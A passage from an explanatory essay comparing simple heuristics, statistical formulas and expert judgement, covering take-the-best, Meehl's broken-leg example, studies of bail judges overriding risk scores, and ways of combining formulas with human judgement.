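One of his comparisons helps to show why. Take-the-best ranks the cues once, using all the pairs of cities that each cue separates. A more careful version re-ranks the remaining cues after each one, using only the pairs that the earlier cues left tied. Those are the only pairs that need a further cue, but there are fewer of them to learn from at each step, and the careful version predicted about as badly as the machine-learning methods. Reichenbach's rule about the narrowest reference class has the same difficulty.

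Take the best doesn't always beat the more careful version. Gigerenzer and Brighton built two artificial worlds in which take the best has no bias. It won in one and lost in the other, and variance accounted for almost all of the difference both times. Whether a simple rule predicts better therefore depends on the kind of problem, and people can't always tell in advance which kind they have.

Simple rules have also done well against elaborate models in business. Retail managers often treat customers who have bought nothing for nine months as inactive, and this rule was more accurate than a statistical model of buying habits. In another study, researchers compared splitting money equally among the available investments with 14 methods that calculate an optimal split from ten years of stock prices. The equal split ranked first on one measure of returns and fifth on another that adjusts for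 risk. Harry Markowitz, who won a Nobel prize for work on the optimal split, split his own retirement savings equally.

In a later comparison involving far more data, Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate the spread of flu and was less accurate than assuming that flu would stay at its most recently reported level.

These results show that complexity can make predictions worse when data are scarce or the world changes quickly. They provide little evidence about today's largest machine-learning systems, since the neural network in the city contest had three layers and at most a few dozen cities to learn from, and Google closed its flu service in 2015. Variance shrinks as data accumulate, so the argument for simple rules also implies that their advantage should fade for problems with millions of relevant and stable examples.

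### Do people decide this way?

There is good evidence that people's choices often agree with the first step of take the best. When people had heard of only one of two cities, they chose it as the larger in 90 to 100% of cases. They still did so more than 90% of the time after experimenters taught them facts that counted against it, such as that it had no top-league football team.

This doesn't prove that they ignored those facts, since someone who weighed everything might well have stayed with the familiar city. Only 15 of the 83 cities in Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data had such a team, so lacking one is weak evidence that a city is small, and the unfamiliar city probably had no team either.

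The evidence on the later steps is more mixed. When a problem is new to them, a substantial proportion of people continue past the first cue that separates the options until two cues favour the same option, which is sensible for someone who doesn't yet know which cues to trust. Gigerenzer and Goldstein also mention that teachers and doctors report using seven or so criteria, while experiments find that they often use only one. They suggest both could be true if a teacher uses several criteria across many essays but settles each grade by a single one.

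Parpart and colleagues raise a doubt about all such evidence. People might weigh every cue but shrink the weights, which would often lead to the same choices as take the best. In that case the rule would predict what they choose without describing how they think. To tell the two apart, experimenters need pairs in which, for example, the best cue favours one city and several weaker cues favour the other. Someone using take the best will always choose the first city, whereas someone who weighs every cue will sometimes choose the second because the weaker cues together outweigh the best one.

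## The broken leg and bail decisions: what people know that a formula leaves out

The methods for comparing German cities all drew on the same few cues. Outside an experiment, a person often knows something that no cue covers. The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should disregard the formula, and the total evidence requirement explains why. If the formula gives a probability of 0.9, that is the probability given facts such as the man's age and habits. The probability given those facts and the broken leg may be 0.02.

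Meehl called a prediction *clinical* if someone makes it by combining the evidence in their head, as a psychiatrist or a parole officer might, and *statistical* if they use a formula or a table to combine it. He accepted that broken-leg cases give clinicians an advantage, but he doubted that clinicians come across many of them.

### When to overrule a formula

An *override* is a person's decision to depart from a formula's recommendation. If the formula gives only yes-or-no answers, an override either corrects a mistake or introduces one. When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overriding helps on average only if the formula is more likely to be wrong than right in the case at hand. If a formula is right nine times in ten, the initial odds are 9 to 1 that it is right, so the person needs a fact that is more than nine times as likely to turn up when the formula is wrong as when it is right.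 If the formula is right six times in ten, the fact needs to be only more than 1.5 times as likely.

The broken leg easily meets this standard. Anyone can check that the leg is broken, and a fresh break keeps nearly everyone at home, whatever their age or habits. The formula leaves it out because too few people in the original data had a broken leg for anyone to estimate its effect. If a fact is common, the builders can add it to the formula and estimate its weight from the data, which is usually better than having each observer guess.

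Suppose the formula predicts a visit to the cinema on 1,000 evenings and is right on 900. On five of the 100 evenings it gets wrong, the man has a broken leg. An observer who overrides the formula only on those five is right 905 times. But suppose she also overrides it on 100 evenings when the man looks tired, and he goes anyway on 80 of them. She corrects 20 mistakes and makes 80 new ones, so she is right only 845 times. Tiredness is relevant evidence, since it doubles the chance that he stays at home, but it isn't strong enough to change the prediction. She would have done better to follow the formula every time, even when his leg was broken.

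### Formulas against experts

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, in medicine, psychology and other fields. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the measure, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the 1996 preface to Meehl's book, where he put the experts' share at "not more than 5 percent", which is slightly too low.

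Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, base a "Golden Rule" on this record: given the same evidence, a formula predicts social matters at least as reliably as an expert, and usually more reliably. They also mention a formula that predicts the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert wine tasters do. The rule doesn't cover the broken leg case, because the observer has evidence that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl thought that such extra information, along with chance, probably explained the few studies in which experts did better.

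But extra information often doesn't help. In Grove and colleagues' analysis, the experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person. Experts can also do worse than a formula even when they are shown its answer. In a 1984 study by Dano Leli and Susan Filskov, a formula for detecting brain damage was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians working from the same data were right in 58%. When the clinicians could also see the formula's result, they improved to 75%, which was still less accurate than the formula alone.

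A formula doesn't need carefully calculated weights to beat experts. In *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (1979), Robyn Dawes discussed formulas that put every cue on a common scale and weight them equally. People choose the cues and decide whether each counts for or against. In one comparison, judges used ten facts about graduate students to predict their grades. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.60 for a formula with equal weights and 0.57 for one with regression weights, tested on new cases. Another example predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. The score was negative for all 12 unhappy couples and only two of the 30 happy ones.

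Dawes concluded that people are good at identifying what matters but bad at combining it. This criticism differs from the one behind the take-the-best heuristic, which saves effort by ignoring most cues. Dawes's conclusion suggests that an expert's knowledge is more useful for building a formula than for correcting its answers.

More recent work mostly agrees. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* re-examines a well-known study in which 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants and predicted who would reoffend. They were right 62% of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial risk score, was right 65%. But the participants learned immediately whether each answer was correct, which judges rarely do. Without that feedback the gap was wider, and algorithms predicted more accurately than people in the paper's three other datasets.

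A 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to do better than both when the people alone were more accurate than the system. That fits the broken leg case, since people who are good at a task are more likely to know when a system has made a mistake. The experiments predate current AI systems, which are more accurate, so a person needs a stronger reason to override them.

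### New York's bail judges

Bail decisions provide a much larger test. In New York City, judges decide whether to release or detain defendants before trial. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes the decision as resting on a prediction of whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm to make this prediction from records of more than half a million cases between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used the defendant's age, charge and criminal record, but not race.

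A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records contain outcomes only for the people judges released. Suppose judges release young men with long records only if their families come to court. Those men may do well, and an algorithm with no information about families would wrongly predict that the jailed men would have done just as well.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using the differences between judges. The courts assigned cases largely by timetable, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to select the riskiest for jail, until the share jailed matched that of a stricter group of judges. Suppose lenient judges release 90 defendants in 100, of whom 18 miss court, and strict judges release 80, of whom 15 do. If the algorithm selects ten of the 90 for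 jail, and six of those ten were among the 18, then 12 of the remaining 80 miss court. That is three fewer than under the strict judges, and the comparison uses only released defendants, whose behavior is known.

The algorithm did better than the stricter judges. In a broader simulation, it either reduced crime, which here mainly means failure to appear, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without raising crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between strict and lenient judges, because the simulation estimated outcomes for jailed defendants from those of similar defendants whom judges had released. Still, some of the judges' choices are hard to defend. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

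Judges see things that the records omit, such as how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. To test whether this helps, the researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. If the unrecorded facts improved decisions, the judges should have done better than this model. They did worse, which suggests that the unrecorded facts mostly added noise. Dawes had reported similar results for models of experts, which apply an expert's usual policy without the expert's lapses. However, an average over all the judges could hide a few who use such information well.

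### Judges who overrule a risk score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, looked for such judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges see a risk score before they decide. The score adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of earlier convictions. It predicts two kinds of misconduct, failing to appear and being arrested again, and comes with a recommendation to release or detain. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. The judges released 83% of defendants. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

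A strict judge might override the score only because she wants to release fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with what the score would have achieved at the same release rate. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, they used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants, but they did this by extending the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100%. For example, if misconduct were 13% among people released by judges who release 80% of a group, and 14% for judges who release 90%, the trend would give 15% if a judge released everyone.

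By this method, 90% of the judges did worse than the score. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been if they had used the score to release the same number of people. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random.

The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the score. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. These figures imply a rate of about 9% among jailed defendants. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, which becomes about six points in the figure for jailed defendants, because they were only 17% of the total. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants, but it would have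 raised the number who committed misconduct from about 13.2 to 14.7 in every 100 defendants.

The other 10% of judges beat the score. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the abstract of the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*. To see what the better judges did differently, they divided the judges into two groups:

| | Weaker judges | Stronger judges |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct compared with the score, at the same release rate | 3.5 points higher | 1.5 points lower |
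| Change in release rate after a shocking case | Down 5.6 points | Up 0.2 points |
| Factors they rated as more important than the other group did | Race and other demographic factors | Mental health, drug use and money |

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often and used the facts it includes in much the same way, so the difference between them seems to come from how they used other information. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. Court officers' warnings, for example that a defendant was a threat to others, do predict misconduct, but the weaker judges gave them too little weight. They also relied more on money bail, while the stronger judges relied more on conditions such as drug treatment.

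The shocking case in the table was the arrest of a different defendant, out on release, for a homicide or another serious violent crime. Usually another judge had released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the case was almost no evidence about the next defendant. The weaker judges still jailed more people over the following four shifts. Their response was like overriding the cinema formula's prediction for one person because somebody else had broken a leg.

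A judge counted as stronger unless the probability that he or she did worse than the score was at least 0.9, so some of the stronger judges may not beat it. But luck doesn't explain all the variation between judges, because those who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too. Years of experience didn't predict which judges were stronger, though former police officers were less likely to be.

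### What the score and the records leave out

One objection is that a judge has more to weigh than the risk of misconduct. Suppose misconduct does 100 units of harm and jailing a defendant usually does 15, but jailing a single parent does 30 because the children must go into care. A judge who wants to minimise total harm should usually release a defendant whose risk is below 0.15, but should release a single parent whose risk is below 0.30. She might then release a parent with a risk of 0.25 and jail someone else with a risk of 0.20. In a comparison based only on misconduct, this would look like a mistake in prediction.

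The objection has less force in the mid-Atlantic city than it would at sentencing, because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also checked whether judges were favouring certain defendants for other reasons, by looking separately at groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge. At least 74% of judges did worse than the score in every group. The researchers didn't report a separate test for parents. A judge who broke the law out of concern for a defendant's children could still defend her choice by her own values, and we can't tell from the study how often this happened.

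The records also show arrests rather than crimes. Suppose that in each of two districts, 20 of 100 released defendants commit a crime, and the police catch half of them in the first district and a quarter in the second. The records will show ten arrests in the first and five in the second, and a score trained on them will rate people from the first district as twice as risky. A judge who corrected for this would appear to predict badly when checked against these records. Two of the fairness criteria from the hiring example, sufficiency and separation, can't reveal the error because both treat the recorded outcome as the truth.

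*A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes a model trained on convictions instead of arrests, since a conviction requires much stronger evidence. This removes some wrongful arrests from the data, but it doesn't correct for unequal policing, because people whom the police never catch are never convicted either. Unequal policing is less of a problem for the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the researchers found a similar pattern when they counted only failures to appear, which depend much less on where the police patrol.

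### Brown's hip and other private choices

A bail formula can be fitted to thousands of earlier cases, but most personal decisions have no such records. Rex Brown spent about 50 years helping managers, officials and private individuals make decisions with *applied decision theory*, which builds a model from a person's own probabilities and utilities. Brown (2012), in *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, concludes that such models have rarely brought people closer to their best decision than unaided judgement, with some significant exceptions. The models capture only some of what a person knows and cares about, and do so imperfectly.

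In 1961 Brown advised a vice-president of Stanley Tools on where to put a regional headquarters. His model used the economic criteria the vice-president had given him, and it recommended southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva because it had an international school for his children. Brown treats the school as a decisive criterion that his model omitted. It was decisive for the vice-president, but the company was paying for the advice and may well have been better served by southern Germany. Overriding a model can bring in a consideration that its builder deliberately left out, and whether this is an improvement depends on whose decision it is.

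When Brown was 55, he used a model to decide whether to replace an arthritic hip at once or wait ten years. He valued surgery now at 90 if it lasted and at 50 if he needed a second operation, which he gave a probability of 0.4. Surgery therefore scored 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74, against 60 for waiting. He had the operation, and his surgeon told him to avoid jolting the hip. Two months later he went to a high-impact aerobics class and dislodged it. Brown had considered the danger of jolts, but he blames wishful thinking for his confidence that he would avoid them. The model had no way to correct a judgement that was too optimistic.

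In another case, Brown used informal reasoning to override a general rule. At 77, he told his doctor that he had lost ten pounds in a year, and the doctor recommended waiting, as was normal in such cases. Brown reasoned that cancer was more common at his age and that a steady loss of a pound a month would be surprising if he were healthy. He asked for tests, which found pancreatic cancer early enough for surgeons to remove it. He used no numbers, but he credits his training in the theory. This was a real broken-leg case because the general rule didn't allow for the pattern of his weight loss. But it is a single success that he chose to report, and a fair assessment would also have to count people who insist on tests and turn out to be well.

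Brown thinks models are useful when a decision depends on a question of degree, as when his daughter compared the probability of delivering twins naturally with how bad a late caesarean would be. He generally advises *plural evaluation*, which means reaching a judgement in several ways, including by intuition, and then reconciling the answers.

Brown's scepticism conflicts with Meehl's and Dawes's findings less than it seems to. Meehl and Dawes studied repeated predictions that can be checked against outcomes. Brown wrote about one-off choices, in which the best decision depends on the person's own aims and there is no known right answer to check it against. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, so it can show how models go wrong but not how often intuition does better.

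### Ways of combining a formula with judgement

Brown admits that reconciling a formula with a person's judgement is "still an undeveloped art". For repeated decisions such as bail, there are several possible designs, which differ in how much they let a person change.

The most common design gives people the formula's recommendation and lets them decide. Its effect depends on more than the formula's accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed. The recommendation therefore gave the judges no new evidence about the defendant. Albright suggests that it changed the consequences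 of certain decisions for judges, perhaps because a judge who follows a recommendation gets less blame if something goes wrong.

Public pressure can lead judges to override recommendations less often. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. They soon returned to their earlier behavior, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Getting judges to follow the score more often is therefore not enough, because the benefit depends on which overrides they give up.

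A stricter design limits overrides to certain reasons. In the mid-Atlantic city, court officers could recommend departing from the score only in specified situations and with a supervisor's approval, and they did so in about 8% of cases. The judges, who could override for any reason, did so in 18%. A short list of permitted reasons would stop a judge from jailing someone because of another defendant's crime. But it would also prevent overrides for any broken leg that nobody foresaw when writing the list, even though unforeseen cases most need a person to notice them.

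A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the score would have trouble identifying them. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 people, so chance alone gives a judge's misconduct rate a standard error of about 1.6 points. The average gap between the judges and the score was only 2.4 points. The researchers say their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well each judge performs. A court could learn more by waiting years for further cases, but until then it would be guessing which judges are best.

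Asking people to record their reasons restricts them less and produces evidence that others can use. If a court recorded the reason for every override, researchers could compare outcomes across reasons and see which ones had improved decisions. Common reasons that work, such as the officers' warnings, could be added to the formula, and the court could tell judges to stop relying on reasons that don't, such as an out-of-state address. The records would be less useful if judges wrote down whatever reason sounded most respectable. Very rare reasons would remain a matter of judgement because there would never be enough cases to test them.

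Some exceptions affect every case at once. While researchers were developing a new eight-factor, 25-point release score for New York, the state passed a law requiring judges to release most people charged with misdemeanours or nonviolent felonies. *Algorithm Helps New York Decide Who Goes Free Before Trial* reports that the researchers had to check whether their predictions still held, which they did after slight adjustments. It is better for the builders to correct the formula once for such a change than for every judge to correct it separately.

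Another possibility is to feed the judge's own estimate into the formula as one more cue. The judge writes down a probability before seeing the score, and the formula learns from past cases how much weight it deserves. Suppose the score's estimates are typically off by 0.1 and the judge's by 0.2, and that their errors are independent. The best weight for the judge is then

0.1² ÷ (0.1² + 0.2²) = 0.2

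and the typical error of the combined estimate falls to about 0.09. Even a judge who is much less accurate than the score can therefore improve it. If the judge relies on the same facts as the score, their errors will overlap, and the improvement will be smaller or disappear. The weight is also hard to learn, because jailed defendants have no recorded outcomes.

Giving the observer's estimate a fixed weight doesn't work for the broken leg. If the formula gives a probability of 0.9 that the man will go to the cinema and the observer says 0.02, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 0.72, and the prediction is still that he will go. The weight of 0.2 reflects how accurate the observer is on ordinary evenings, when she has only an impression to go on. A system that averages estimates therefore also needs a way for someone to report why a case is different, and a rule about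 how strong the reason must be.
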